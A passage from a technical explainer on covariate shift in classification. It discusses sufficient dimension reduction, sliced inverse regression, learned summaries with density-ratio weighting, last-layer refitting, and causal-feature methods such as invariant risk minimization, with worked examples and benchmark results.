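for some unknown function g, with d much smaller than the number of features. Many sets of weighted sums can be sufficient. The central subspace contains the directions that all of them share, and it exists if those shared directions are sufficient on their own.

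A central subspace does not always exist. In the four-cell example, X₁ + X₂ is sufficient, and X₁ + 2X₂ is also sufficient because it takes a different value in each cell. The directions (1, 1) and (1, 2) span lines that meet only at the origin, so there is no central subspace. Even when one exists, *Slicing-free Inverse Regression in High-dimensional Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2023) calls estimating it without a model of the label "a very ambitious goal".

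The best-known method is sliced inverse regression, which Ker-Chau Li introduced in 1991. It reverses the usual regression. Instead of estimating how the label depends on many features, it estimates how the average features depend on the label, which is easier because the label is a single variable. It has five steps:

1. Divide the source cases into slices with similar labels. With a yes-or-no label, the slices are the two classes.
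2. Average the features in each slice.
3. Compute M, the covariance matrix of these averages, and Σ, the covariance matrix of all the features.
4. Find the directions v for which vᵀMv is largest relative to vᵀΣv. In these directions, the slice averages differ most compared with the overall spread of the features.
5. Use v₁·x, …, v_d·x as the summary.

With a yes-or-no label, there are only two class averages, and they differ in only one direction, so the method finds at most one weighted sum. That is sometimes enough, as in the earlier example where naive Bayes kept only X₁. The class averages there differ by (2, 0), but the two features are correlated. Step 4 corrects for the correlation and finds X₁ − 0.5X₂, which is sufficient.

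*A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression* (2018) notes that sliced inverse regression gives the maximum likelihood estimate of the central subspace when the features are normally distributed within each class. Strictly, the classes must also share a covariance matrix.

### When inverse regression fails

Sliced inverse regression requires that, given the sufficient weighted sums, the expected value of every feature is a linear function of those sums. This is called the linearity condition. Because the sums are sufficient, the average features depend on the label only through them. The linearity condition then ensures that the differences between slice averages, after the correction for Σ, lie in the central subspace.

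Suppose that X₁ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that η is 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 at these values. X₂ equals X₁² plus independent noise with variance 2/9. X₁ is sufficient, but the expected value of X₂ given X₁ is X₁², which is not linear in X₁. The class averages differ by 0.83 in X₁ and 0.28 in X₂, and the method chooses X₁ + 0.5X₂. This summary is not sufficient because it includes the irrelevant noise in X₂. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* (2017) describes the same kind of error for features that are not elliptically symmetric, meaning that their density is not constant on ellipses around a centre.

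Elliptical symmetry in the features guarantees the linearity condition, and a developer can look for this symmetry without labels. But *Test function* (2011) points out that nobody can check the condition itself, because it refers to the unknown central subspace. Li considered the condition mild because most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are close to normal.

The method also misses symmetric dependence, even when linearity holds. Suppose both low and high blood potassium are dangerous. Potassium, in standard units, is normally distributed with mean 0 in the source. The risk is 0.5 if potassium is more than one unit from 0 and 0.1 otherwise. Potassium averages 0 in both classes, so the method leaves it out of the summary. If its mean rises to 1 in the target, the overall risk rises from 0.23 to 0.31, and a summary unrelated to potassium will not reflect the change.

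*Model-based SIR for dimension reduction* (Scrucca, 2015) deals with this by fitting a mixture of normal distributions to the features in each slice and comparing the averages of the mixture's components. High-risk patients would then form two groups, one with low potassium and one with high. In a simulation with 200 cases, five features and a symmetric curve, this method found a direction 4.9 degrees from the true one, while sliced inverse regression was off by 88 degrees. With noisier data and small samples, Scrucca's method did slightly worse than older methods designed for symmetric dependence.

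### Nonlinear summaries

Weighted sums of the features can fail to reduce the dimension even when a single number is sufficient. In the earlier example from Devroye and colleagues, where η(x) = exp(−c‖x‖), the length ‖x‖ is sufficient, but a sufficient summary made of weighted sums would need as many sums as there are features.

Kernel versions of inverse regression replace the features with many nonlinear functions, each measuring how similar a case is to one of the training cases. They assume that η depends on a few weighted sums of these functions and try to find those sums. They can detect some symmetric dependence, because the average of X² can differ between classes even when the average of X does not.

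Neural networks learn the nonlinear functions from the data. *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2024) studies networks trained to minimize squared error. A limit on the rank of the first layer makes the output depend on only d weighted sums of the features. As the sample grows, these sums converge to the smallest set that determines the expected label. For a yes-or-no label, the expected label is η, so the limiting sums are sufficient. The result assumes that η depends on only d weighted sums and that the developer knows d.

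*Belted and Ensembled Neural Network for Linear and Nonlinear Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2024) places a narrow layer inside a neural network, so the summary can be nonlinear. The method requires only that η depend on a few functions that the network can approximate. But the error of the learned summary shrinks at the same rate as that of a regression on all the features. For a yes-or-no label, that regression estimates η, so learning the summary does not avoid the problem of estimating η from all the features. *Fréchet Cumulative Covariance Net for Deep Nonlinear Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2025) also derives an error rate for a neural method, assuming that the functions it learns are smooth.

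### Early attempts to reduce before weighting

Even if learning a summary is as hard as estimating η, the summary can still be useful, because correcting for covariate shift often also requires the density ratio. If the summary is sufficient and the predictor is flexible, the source's class probabilities are valid on the target and weights are unnecessary. But a simple predictor, such as a straight line, may not fit η everywhere, and weighting then makes it fit best where the target cases are.

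Wang and Rudin (2017), in *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift*, project the features onto one, two or three dimensions before weighting. They choose the projection that minimizes an estimate of the target loss plus a penalty on large weights. One simulation has 12 features and a numeric label with mean 0.2|X₁| + |X₂|. X₁ and X₂ are uniform between −1 and 1 in the source and between 0 and 1 in the target. The other ten features shift strongly but have no effect on the label. A straight line fitted to predict the label from X₂ is flat in the source, where the relation is V-shaped, but has slope 1 in the target.

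With 200 cases, their method had an average absolute error of 0.14. Ordinary training, weighting by all the features, a random projection and sliced inverse regression had errors of about 0.25. Wang and Rudin say sliced inverse regression failed because it ignores the shift, but the symmetric dependence is enough to explain the failure.

In this example, X₂ is valid for this target even though it is not sufficient. The average of |X₁| is 0.5 in both populations, so the expected label given X₂ is 0.1 + |X₂| in both.

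In a second simulation, X₂ equals X₁ or −X₁ in the source, with equal probability. The expected source label is 1.2|X₁| given X₁ and 1.2|X₂| given X₂, so the method cannot identify which feature will predict better in the target. It gave the two features almost equal weight, and its error rose to 0.22. Wang and Rudin attribute the increase to bias from dimension reduction. However, the source cases now lie on two lines while the target cases fill a square. The source therefore does not cover the target, and weighting by all the features could not have worked either.

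The method helped on some real datasets but not others. In one study, Wang and Rudin used survey data on 4,517 people of all ages to predict depression among people aged 18 to 24. Projecting 27 features onto one dimension helped most when few cases were labelled, and less when 1,500 were.

In 2019, Stojanov and colleagues combined sufficient dimension reduction with weighting. If the summary is sufficient, weighting the source data by the summary's density ratio gives the correct target loss for any predictor that uses the summary. Maia Polo and Vicente object that this analysis treats the summary as given in advance, but in practice it depends on the training data.

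### Learning the summary, the weights and the predictor

Jiao and colleagues analyse a method that learns all three from data, using a separate sample for each stage:

1. **Learn a summary.** A neural network maps the p features to d numbers. Training on labelled source cases rewards dependence between these numbers and the label, and penalizes departures from a standard normal distribution.
2. **Estimate its density ratio.** A classifier learns to distinguish source from target cases using only the d numbers. Its output gives the density ratio of the summary.
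3. **Fit a predictor.** A second network predicts the label from the summary, using labelled source cases weighted by the estimated ratio.

The first stage uses only source data, unlike the matching methods discussed earlier, so the summary's distribution can differ between source and target. The weights correct for that difference.

The first stage measures dependence by distance covariance, which is zero exactly when two variables are independent. But maximizing it does not guarantee sufficiency. *Transfer Learning through Enhanced Sufficient Representation* (Ge, Zhou and Huang, 2025) uses the same measure and assumes that no function of the features can have a higher distance covariance with the label than the features themselves. Jiao and colleagues show that this is false, since multiplying the features by 10 also multiplies their distance covariance with the label by 10 without adding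 any information. An insufficient summary with a large scale could therefore score higher than a sufficient one. The normal distribution penalty limits the scale but does not preserve information about the label.

### Rates that depend on fewer dimensions

The main theorem concerns the excess loss, which is how much worse the fitted predictor does in the target than the best possible one. Let n be the number of labelled cases in the third stage and m the size of the sample used to estimate the density ratio. The smoothness β is roughly the number of derivatives that the log-odds and the log density ratio have, and the table assumes the same β throughout. The bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

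| Predictor uses | Weights use | Bound on excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary | n^(−β/(2β+d)) + m^(−β/(2β+d)) |
| Summary | All features | n^(−β/(2β+d)) + m^(−β/(2β+p)) |
| All features | All features | n^(−β/(2β+p)) + m^(−β/(2β+p)) |

With β = 2 and a summary of 5 dimensions, the second term shrinks as m^(−2/9), so halving it takes about 23 (2^4.5) times as much data. With 100 features, it shrinks as m^(−1/52), so halving it takes about 4.5 quadrillion (2^52) times as much.

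These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that weighting by all the features will always do this badly. But in practice, standard density ratio estimators do get worse quickly as the number of variables grows. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that two such estimators captured the general shape of the ratio with two variables but did much worse with ten. These estimators approximate the ratio by adding up simple functions. For a ratio with smoothness 2, an approximation error of 0.1 takes on the order of 10 functions in two dimensions and 100,000 in ten.

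A learned summary can also make the density ratio less smooth, which offsets some of the gain. If the ratio has smoothness 2 over 100 features, a 5-dimensional summary loses its advantage when the smoothness of its own ratio falls to 0.1.

The more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the fitted summary is exactly sufficient. Jiao and colleagues prove a second theorem that assumes instead that a network that nearly maximizes the training objective is correspondingly close to a sufficient summary. The high-dimensional problem is now learning the summary rather than estimating the density ratio, and this adds an error term that depends on all p features. With 100 features, a sufficient summary of smoothness 2 and log-odds of smoothness at least 1, halving this term still takes 2^52 times as many labelled cases.

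The term is harmless if the sufficient summary is a very smooth function of the features. When the first and third stages have similar amounts of data and the log-odds have smoothness of at least 1, the summary must be p/d times as smooth as the log-odds. With 100 features and a 5-dimensional summary, that is 20 times as smooth. The bound also includes an error from the normal distribution penalty, which more data may not remove.

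### The cost of weighting by irrelevant features

A sufficient summary reduces the variance of the weighted loss even if the density ratios are known exactly. Let ℓ be the loss of a fixed predictor that uses the summary T, and let r_T be the summary's density ratio. Jiao and colleagues prove that

Var_P(r(X) ℓ) − Var_P(r_T(T) ℓ) = E_P[ℓ² Var_P(r(X) | T)].

The right-hand side is never negative. Since r_T is the average of r among source cases with the same summary value, weighting by r_T instead of r removes the variation in weights among those cases. Under sufficiency, this variation is unrelated to the label, so the average weighted loss does not change.

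In the four-cell example with T = X₁ + X₂ and the best predictor under log loss, the variance of the weighted loss is 0.435 with weights from both features and 0.348 with weights from the sum. The variance falls because the cells (0, 1) and (1, 0) both receive a weight of 1 instead of 1.6 and 0.4. Estimating the target loss to a given precision therefore takes about a fifth fewer cases.

Jiao and colleagues also give a model in which the first stage provably learns a sufficient summary. The p source features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Only one feature affects the label, but the developer does not know which:

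η(x) = ½ + a(x_j* − ½).

In the target, the density of each feature x_j is multiplied by 1 + τ_j(2x_j − 1). The first stage only has to choose one of the p features, and it chooses the wrong one with probability at most Cpe^(−cN), where N is the number of labelled cases it uses and C and c are positive constants. This bound falls exponentially in N, so N needs to grow only in proportion to log n. The final rate is then the one-dimensional rate.

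To measure the cost of irrelevant shifts, they use the simplest possible predictor, which gives every case the same probability. The comparison is with the best such constant in the target. When there is enough target data to estimate the weights accurately, the excess loss is approximately

- A/n with weights from the chosen feature,
- (A/n) × ∏(1 + τ_j²/3) with weights from all the features, where the product runs over the irrelevant ones.

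Each shifted irrelevant feature therefore multiplies the excess loss by 1 + τ_j²/3. If τ_j is 0.9 for each of 19 irrelevant features, the total factor is 1.27¹⁹, or about 94.

Without weights, the excess loss does not shrink to zero, because the constant stays at the source's class prior of 0.5. If a = 0.8 and the relevant feature also has τ = 0.9, the target's class prior is 0.62 and the excess loss stays near 0.029. A is then about 0.59, so weighting by all 20 features gives an excess loss of about 55/n. By these approximations, weighting by all 20 features is worse than not weighting until n reaches about 1,900.

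The model shows that the whole procedure can work, but choosing one feature from a short list is much easier than training a network to find an unknown nonlinear summary. Extending the proof to such networks is still an open problem.

### Experiments with learned summaries

Jiao and colleagues compared their method with three variants on two simulated and four real datasets. The table shows percent accuracy in the target.

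| Dataset | Summary, weights from summary | Summary, no weights | Summary, weights from all features | No summary, weights from all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 91.08 | 84.82 | 81.55 | 71.72 |
| Circle | 97.02 | 95.21 | 96.40 | 95.70 |
| Haberman | 70.00 | 66.67 | 66.67 | 50.00 |
| Blood | 74.42 | 62.99 | 65.98 | 50.62 |
| Office-Caltech | 68.93 | 66.67 | 67.19 | 36.98 |
| Breast cancer | 92.19 | 90.63 | 90.63 | 89.06 |

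Their method did best on every dataset. On Moon, the summary's predictions were worse with weights computed from all the features than with no weights, which the theory suggests can happen. Circle and Moon suit the method by construction, because each uses a random matrix to expand only two underlying variables into 1,024 features.

Some of the differences are very small. The breast cancer figures match 59, 58, 58 and 57 correct predictions out of 64, and the Haberman figures match 21, 20, 20 and 15 out of 30, so the lead in each case may be only one patient. Jiao and colleagues did not report how much the results varied between runs.

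The experiments also weaken the weights by raising each ratio to a power below 1. For the breast cancer data the power is 0.1, which turns a ratio of 10 into 1.26. The method is then close to unweighted training. The theorems do not cover this change. Accuracy also does not measure whether the class probabilities are valid.

Office-Caltech contains photographs of ten kinds of object from four sources: Amazon, Caltech, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. A separate comparison used each source in turn as the target and the other three as training data. The networks started either from random weights or from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

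| Target | Random start: ordinary training | Random start: Jiao and colleagues | Pretrained: ordinary training | Pretrained: Jiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 59.2 | 76.6 | 95.8 | 85.9 |
| Caltech | 35.3 | 56.9 | 87.5 | 76.9 |
| Webcam | 52.5 | 67.8 | 100.0 | 83.4 |
| SLR camera | 71.0 | 87.5 | 91.5 | 100.0 |

From a random start, the method beat ordinary training and nine adaptation methods on all four targets. With pretrained networks, it did worse than all ten on three targets and better than all ten on the fourth, the SLR photographs. Perhaps the first stage overwrites useful features that the network already had, but Jiao and colleagues did not measure how close the summaries were to sufficient, so the cause is uncertain. These results favour ordinary training for a developer who can start from a pretrained network.

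### What pretrained features keep

The information that a pretrained network's features keep depends on the task it was trained on. CLIP, for example, trains one network on images and another on captions so that an image and its own caption receive similar representations. *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (Gui, Ma and Ma, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, ideal training of this kind keeps the information shared by the two types of data, in as few dimensions as that information requires. In one simulation, two sets of 20 variables had two variables in common. The networks could use three dimensions but learned representations that used only two.

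This is good for a label that both the image and the caption reveal, such as the kind of animal in a photograph, but bad for one that captions do not mention. Suppose that the caption of an X-ray names only the body part. If the image's representation matches the caption's perfectly, it cannot contain any information about a fracture that the caption does not. It may therefore be useless for diagnosis even if it captures everything that images and captions share. Gui and colleagues also assume ideal training over all possible functions, so their theorem does not establish what information any particular network has kept.

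### Refitting the last layer

With some labelled target cases, a developer can test how much information a classification network's features T have kept. The network's last layer turns T into class probabilities. The developer freezes the other layers and refits only the last one to the target labels. Refitting can correct outdated class probabilities, but it cannot restore information that T has lost.

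The earlier breakdown of the Brier score shows how much each problem adds to the error. If T = X₁ in the four-cell example, outdated class probabilities add 0.014 to the score in the target, lost information adds 0.026, and 0.170 would remain even with both features. Ideal refitting removes only the 0.014, lowering the score from 0.210 to 0.196, so most of the avoidable error in this example comes from lost information.

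If T is sufficient in the source, the source covers the target, and covariate shift holds, then ideal refitting gains nothing. So a clear gain means at least one of these conditions fails. If the refitted classifier is as good as one that uses all the features, T is nearly sufficient in the target but may not be sufficient in the source.

In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson applied refitting to photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appeared on water, so networks learned to rely partly on the background and often misclassified birds on unusual backgrounds. Refitting the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background raised accuracy on the worst combination from about 75% to about 93%. The features had therefore kept most of the information about the bird, and the main problem was how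 the last layer used it.

In the same year, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski refitted the last layer using data from all the populations in a benchmark, including the target. Target accuracy improved so much that they concluded ordinary training may already learn sufficient features. By "sufficient" they meant good enough for accurate predictions, which is weaker than P(Y | T) = P(Y | X). The digit experiments by Johansson and colleagues, described earlier, showed the same pattern.

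The more recent Office-Caltech results are consistent with this, although nobody refitted a last layer. A pretrained network with ordinary training classified every webcam test image correctly, so neither lost information nor changed class probabilities reduced its accuracy on those images. But high accuracy does not rule out lost information, so a developer testing for sufficiency should compare log loss or Brier scores after refitting.

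The last layer is usually linear, so it may be unable to use information that the features still contain. More information then seems lost than actually is. A linear layer can also make the class probabilities seem to have changed when they have not. In Wang and Rudin's first simulation, the expected label given X₂ is the same in both populations, but refitting a straight line changes its slope from 0 to 1 and greatly reduces the error. Comparing flexible predictors avoids both mistakes but requires more target labels.

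If refitting shows that information is missing, the developer has to add features rather than refit the last layer again. Ge and colleagues propose keeping the summary learned from the source and using target labels to learn an additional component, independent of that summary, so that the two together are sufficient in the target. Their method also allows the target label to differ from the source label, in which case a summary sufficient for the old label may not be sufficient for the new one. The added component can be much simpler than a new summary if the old summary contains most of the relevant information. If the old summary contains none, the developer has to learn a sufficient summary from the target labels alone.

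## Are the measured inputs themselves sufficient?

The measured inputs are often not sufficient, at least in records about people and places. Most of the results so far assume that the class probability given the features X is the same in the source and the target. But X is a summary of everything that bears on the label, so this assumption can fail in the same way that a summary of X can. In census and traffic data, most large drops in accuracy between places came mainly from changes in the class probability given X. When it changes, a subset of X can remain valid without being sufficient. Several methods search for such subsets, but ordinary training on all the features has often beaten them on realistic benchmarks.

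### The recorded features are already a summary

Let W stand for everything that bears on the label, whether or not anyone recorded it. For a stroke, W might include smoking, income and how regularly a patient takes medicine, as well as the age and diagnoses on the record. The features X are a function of W, so they are a summary of it. Suppose that covariate shift holds for W. By Tasche's theorem, the class probability given X then stays valid under every covered shift in W if and only if X is sufficient for W:

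P(Y=1 | X) = P(Y=1 | W).

If X is not sufficient, some shift in W breaks covariate shift for X before a developer has reduced anything.

Suppose two hospitals record diabetes but not smoking. Smokers make up 20% of patients at the first hospital and 50% at the second, whether or not the patients have diabetes. Patients with the same diabetes and smoking status have the same risk of stroke at both hospitals.

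| Diabetes | Risk for non-smokers | Risk for smokers | Overall risk, first hospital | Overall risk, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1% | 3% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Yes | 3% | 9% | 4.2% | 6.0% |

The risk is 43% higher at the second hospital for every value of the recorded feature. If diabetes is equally common at both hospitals, the unlabelled records have the same distribution, so weighting by the density ratio of X cannot correct these risks. Smoking was never recorded, so a developer cannot restore it as they could a feature they had dropped from the data.

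The condition becomes stricter as variables are added to W. Tasche points out that if a set of variables determines the label, any two populations satisfy the equality that defines covariate shift for that set. X can be sufficient for such a set only if X determines the label too. For example, if a patient's risk of stroke given their medical record is 2%, the record doesn't determine whether they will have a stroke, so it isn't sufficient for such a set.

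Like any summary, X can be valid for a particular target without being sufficient. This happens if patients with the same record have the same mix of unrecorded traits in both populations. How often real populations come close to this is an empirical question.

### How often class probabilities change

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied five datasets from the US census and from traffic records. They trained models in one state, city or year and tested them in another. To find out why accuracy fell, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which requires labels from both populations:

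1. Train a classifier to tell source from target cases, and use it to construct a shared distribution of features. This distribution gives most weight to feature values that are common in both populations.
2. Measure how the model's error changes when the features move from the source distribution to the shared one, with the source's class probabilities.
3. Keep the shared distribution and switch to the target's class probabilities. The change in error at this step is the part due to changed class probabilities.
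4. Move the features from the shared distribution to the target's. The changes in steps 2 and 4 together are the part due to changed features.

The table shows seven of their comparisons.

| Label | Source → target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
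| Taxi ride of at least 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income of at least $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last comparison by resampling Californians by age, to see what a shift in the features alone would look like. The others are natural. In 87.2% of the 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, changed class probabilities accounted for over half of the drop. (The paper's introduction puts the figure at 80%.)

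These figures describe pairs in which a model had already failed badly, so they do not show how often class probabilities change between any two populations. Some of the changes are also unsurprising, because the income label uses the same dollar threshold in California and Puerto Rico, where the economies and the cost of living differ greatly. Class probabilities seemed to carry over much better between demographic groups, such as from white men to non-white women in an older census dataset. A model trained on the white men did almost as well on the non-white women as the best model for that group.

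Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features are the main cause, and they tested this for the shift from California to Puerto Rico. The class probabilities for income differed most among people with a college education, especially in fields such as business, law and education. Jobs in these fields depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census. The drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. From California to South Dakota, the same feature made no significant difference. Adding a feature helps only with shifts that involve that feature, and another target may differ in something else that nobody recorded.

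The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expands this work, covering eight datasets, 172 pairs of populations and 45 methods. Changed class probabilities were still the most common kind of shift, and methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which tests methods on 7,650 shifts between places, also attributes such changes to missing variables and hidden common causes.

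Images are often different, because when people label a photograph by looking at it, the image contains nearly everything that determines the label. X is then close to sufficient for W, and Liu and colleagues expect large changes in class probability only if the labels are very noisy. This argument would not cover an X-ray labeled from a later biopsy, because the biopsy can reveal something the image does not show.

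### When dropping a feature helps

A subset of X can be valid even when covariate shift fails for X. Suppose X₁ is a cause of the label and X₂ is an effect. X₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label equals X₁ in 80% of cases. X₂ equals the label 90% of the time in the source but only 50% in the target, perhaps because the target hospital uses a worthless version of a test.

| (X₁, X₂) | Class probability in source | Class probability in target |
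|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| (1, 0) | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| (1, 1) | 0.97 | 0.80 |

Given X₁ alone, the class probability is 0.2 or 0.8 in both populations. X₁ is therefore valid in the target, even though it is not sufficient in the source, where X₂ adds a great deal of information. This does not contradict Tasche's theorem, which covers only targets where the class probability given all the features is unchanged. Here that probability changes because the shift affects how the label produces X₂, but not the relation between X₁ and the label.

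A model trained on both features in the source predicts whatever X₂ indicates, so its accuracy falls from 90% in the source to 50% in the target. Its Brier score rises from 0.075 to 0.296, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every case a probability of 50%. A model trained on X₁ alone has an accuracy of 80% and a Brier score of 0.16 in both populations.

However, dropping X₂ is not always better. If X₂ still agreed with the label 85% of the time in the target, the class probabilities given both features would differ from those in the source, but the source model would be right more often than one that used only X₁. The model with both features is more accurate if the agreement in the target is above 80%, and has a better Brier score if it is above about 75%. The most accurate set of features may therefore be one whose class probabilities are no longer valid.

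Knowledge of causes and effects can identify which features are safe to use. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) gives an example about skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. One symptom changes between populations with different skin tones, and the other may or may not. The two causes are safe to use if they produce the disease in the same way in both populations. Adding the other symptom would improve predictions, but it is safe only if that symptom has not shifted, which can't be determined from source data alone.

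### Searching for valid subsets

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction in 2016. It needs labelled data from several source populations and has three steps:

1. For every subset of the features, test whether the label's distribution given that subset is the same in all the source populations.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Return the features that all of those subsets have in common.

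If the label's direct causes produce it in the same way everywhere, and no hidden variable interferes, the set of direct causes will pass the test. The result then contains only direct causes, apart from testing errors.

Suppose the example above has two source populations. X₂ agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first and 70% in the second, and X₁ equals 1 in 50% of cases in the first and 70% in the second. Only the subset containing just X₁ passes, so the method returns X₁. But if X₁ has the same distribution in both populations, the overall class frequency is also the same, so the empty set passes too and the method returns nothing. According to Kostin and colleagues, this often happens in practice, when the source populations are not varied enough or a hidden variable affects the label. The number of subsets is another obstacle, since 20 features have more than a million.

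Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids testing every subset. It learns a representation T and a single classifier that must be optimal for T in every source population. Under log loss or squared error, the optimal classifier outputs the class probability given T, so this probability must be the same in every source population. The goal is to minimize loss among the representations that meet this requirement.

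That preference for low loss is risky if the source populations are too similar. Suppose X₂ agrees with the label 90% of the time in both. The pair (X₁, X₂) then meets the requirement and predicts better than X₁, so invariant risk minimization keeps X₂ and fails in the target. Invariant causal prediction still returns X₁ if X₁'s distribution differs between the sources, because both the pair and X₁ alone pass. But X₁ alone is less accurate than the pair in every target where X₂ remains reliable.

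Hidden variables cause a different failure. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) simulates an outcome that rises with a feature X within each population. A hidden variable affects both, and its average differs between populations, so the outcome appears to fall as X rises in the pooled data. Ordinary regression learns this wrong relation, and invariant risk minimization behaves similarly. The hidden variable also changes the relation between X and the outcome from one population to another, so there may be no useful invariant relation.

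Invariant risk minimization can also do worse than ordinary training on images. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports tests on images in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and real photographs. Ordinary training averaged 60.6% accuracy. Invariant risk minimization averaged 58.0% and was less accurate on all four styles. CORAL, which matches feature distributions between populations, averaged 62.4%.

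A stable class probability may also be the wrong property to look for. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, describe three causal structures that each require a different quantity to stay the same across populations: the class probability given the representation, the distribution of the representation within each class, or its overall distribution. Imposing the wrong requirement discards useful information. In the example above, if X₁ becomes more common, its distribution within each class changes, so a method that required that distribution to stay fixed would discard X₁, even though it is the only feature with valid class probabilities.

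Behnam and Wang's method measures how badly each requirement fails and gives most weight to the one that a predictive representation can meet. They report state-of-the-art accuracy on three image benchmarks. The method can tell the three structures apart only if the training populations differ in enough ways.

### Causal features against all features

If causes have more stable relations with the label than other features, models that use only causes should carry over better to new populations. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several populations. For each task, they selected a conservative set of features that influence the label and a larger set of features that arguably influence it, then compared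 both sets with using all features.

Models trained on all the features were more accurate than models trained on only the causal features in every task, both in the original population and in the new one. Using only the causal features did not make the drop in accuracy between the two any smaller. Methods designed to exploit causal structure did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features. Algorithms that look for causes automatically either failed to run or chose features that predicted no better. The results held up when Nastl and Hardt allowed for mistakes in classifying the features.

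Reddy and colleagues applied the same grouping of features to datasets from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). The table shows average percent accuracy, first in the training populations and then in the new one. Group DRO minimizes the loss in the worst-off training group, and VREx penalizes differences in loss between training populations.

| Method | Causal | Causal and arguably causal | All features |
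|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 81.2 → 69.9 | 84.8 → 76.7 | 85.2 → 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 → 69.7 | 81.9 → 73.8 | 83.6 → 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 → 69.6 | 83.8 → 73.5 | 78.4 → 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 67.9 → 61.2 | 68.2 → 63.0 | 71.2 → 64.9 |
| VREx | 54.4 → 56.6 | 62.3 → 63.5 | 59.7 → 63.1 |

The conservative causal set did worst in the new population with every method, but most of the improvement over it came from adding the arguably causal features. With XGBoost, those features added 6.8 points of accuracy, and all the remaining features added only 0.3. With three of the five methods, the remaining features slightly reduced accuracy in the new population. The comparison between methods is less reliable than the comparison between feature sets, because the results are averages over five random choices of settings, and some methods may need more careful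 tuning than others.

*When Shift Happens* attributes the advantage of more features to hidden variables that affect both the features and the label. If such a variable shifts, so does the class probability given the known causes. A feature that carries information about the hidden variable can make predictions more stable, even if it does not cause the label. English proficiency may have been such a feature in Puerto Rico. Each such feature can bring X closer to being sufficient for W. Reddy and colleagues prove a version of this for features that are neither causes nor effects of the label. The result does not extend to effects, as X₂ shows in the example above.

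*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects to Nastl and Hardt's test. Several of the features they classified as causal had an unstable relation with the label, while some non-causal features had a stable one. On this reading, the results show that the assumptions behind causal prediction failed in these datasets, but not how well it works when they hold. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it helps a developer little, because a developer would also have to choose causes from background knowledge and would need labels from several populations to check whether the chosen features' relation to the label is stable.

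The benchmarks also contain few features like X₂. According to Reddy and colleagues, in 11 of 16 datasets from recent benchmark studies the features are causes of the label, and in the other five, causes far outnumber effects. The results are therefore good evidence against discarding features merely because they are not known causes, but much weaker evidence about diagnosis from symptoms and tests, where the main features are often effects of the label. The results also concern accuracy, so they do not show that class probabilities given all the features were valid.

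### Keeping unstable features

With data from the target distribution, a developer may be able to keep an unstable feature and correct its relation to the label. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of telling cows from camels. Grass or sand in the background is an unreliable clue, but it can help when the animal is hard to make out. The paper describes Stable Feature Boosting, a method by Eastwood and colleagues that uses predictions from stable features to relearn how unstable ones relate to the label, without needing target labels.

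In the example with X₁ and X₂, predicting that the label equals X₁ gives a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. Among target cases with X₂ = 1, half have X₁ = 1. Applying the adjusted count formula to these cases gives

P(Y=1 | X₂=1) = (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5,

so X₂ has become uninformative. If X₂ agreed with the label 30% of the time in the target, 38% of these cases would have X₁ = 1 and the formula would give 0.3. The developer could then use X₂ in reverse.

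The correction requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given the label. It also assumes that both the class probability given X₁ and the error rates of X₁ stay the same, which is possible only if the class prior also stays the same. Li and colleagues allow the class prior to change. Reddy and colleagues note that ordinary training remained competitive with Stable Feature Boosting on a medical dataset not constructed for the purpose.

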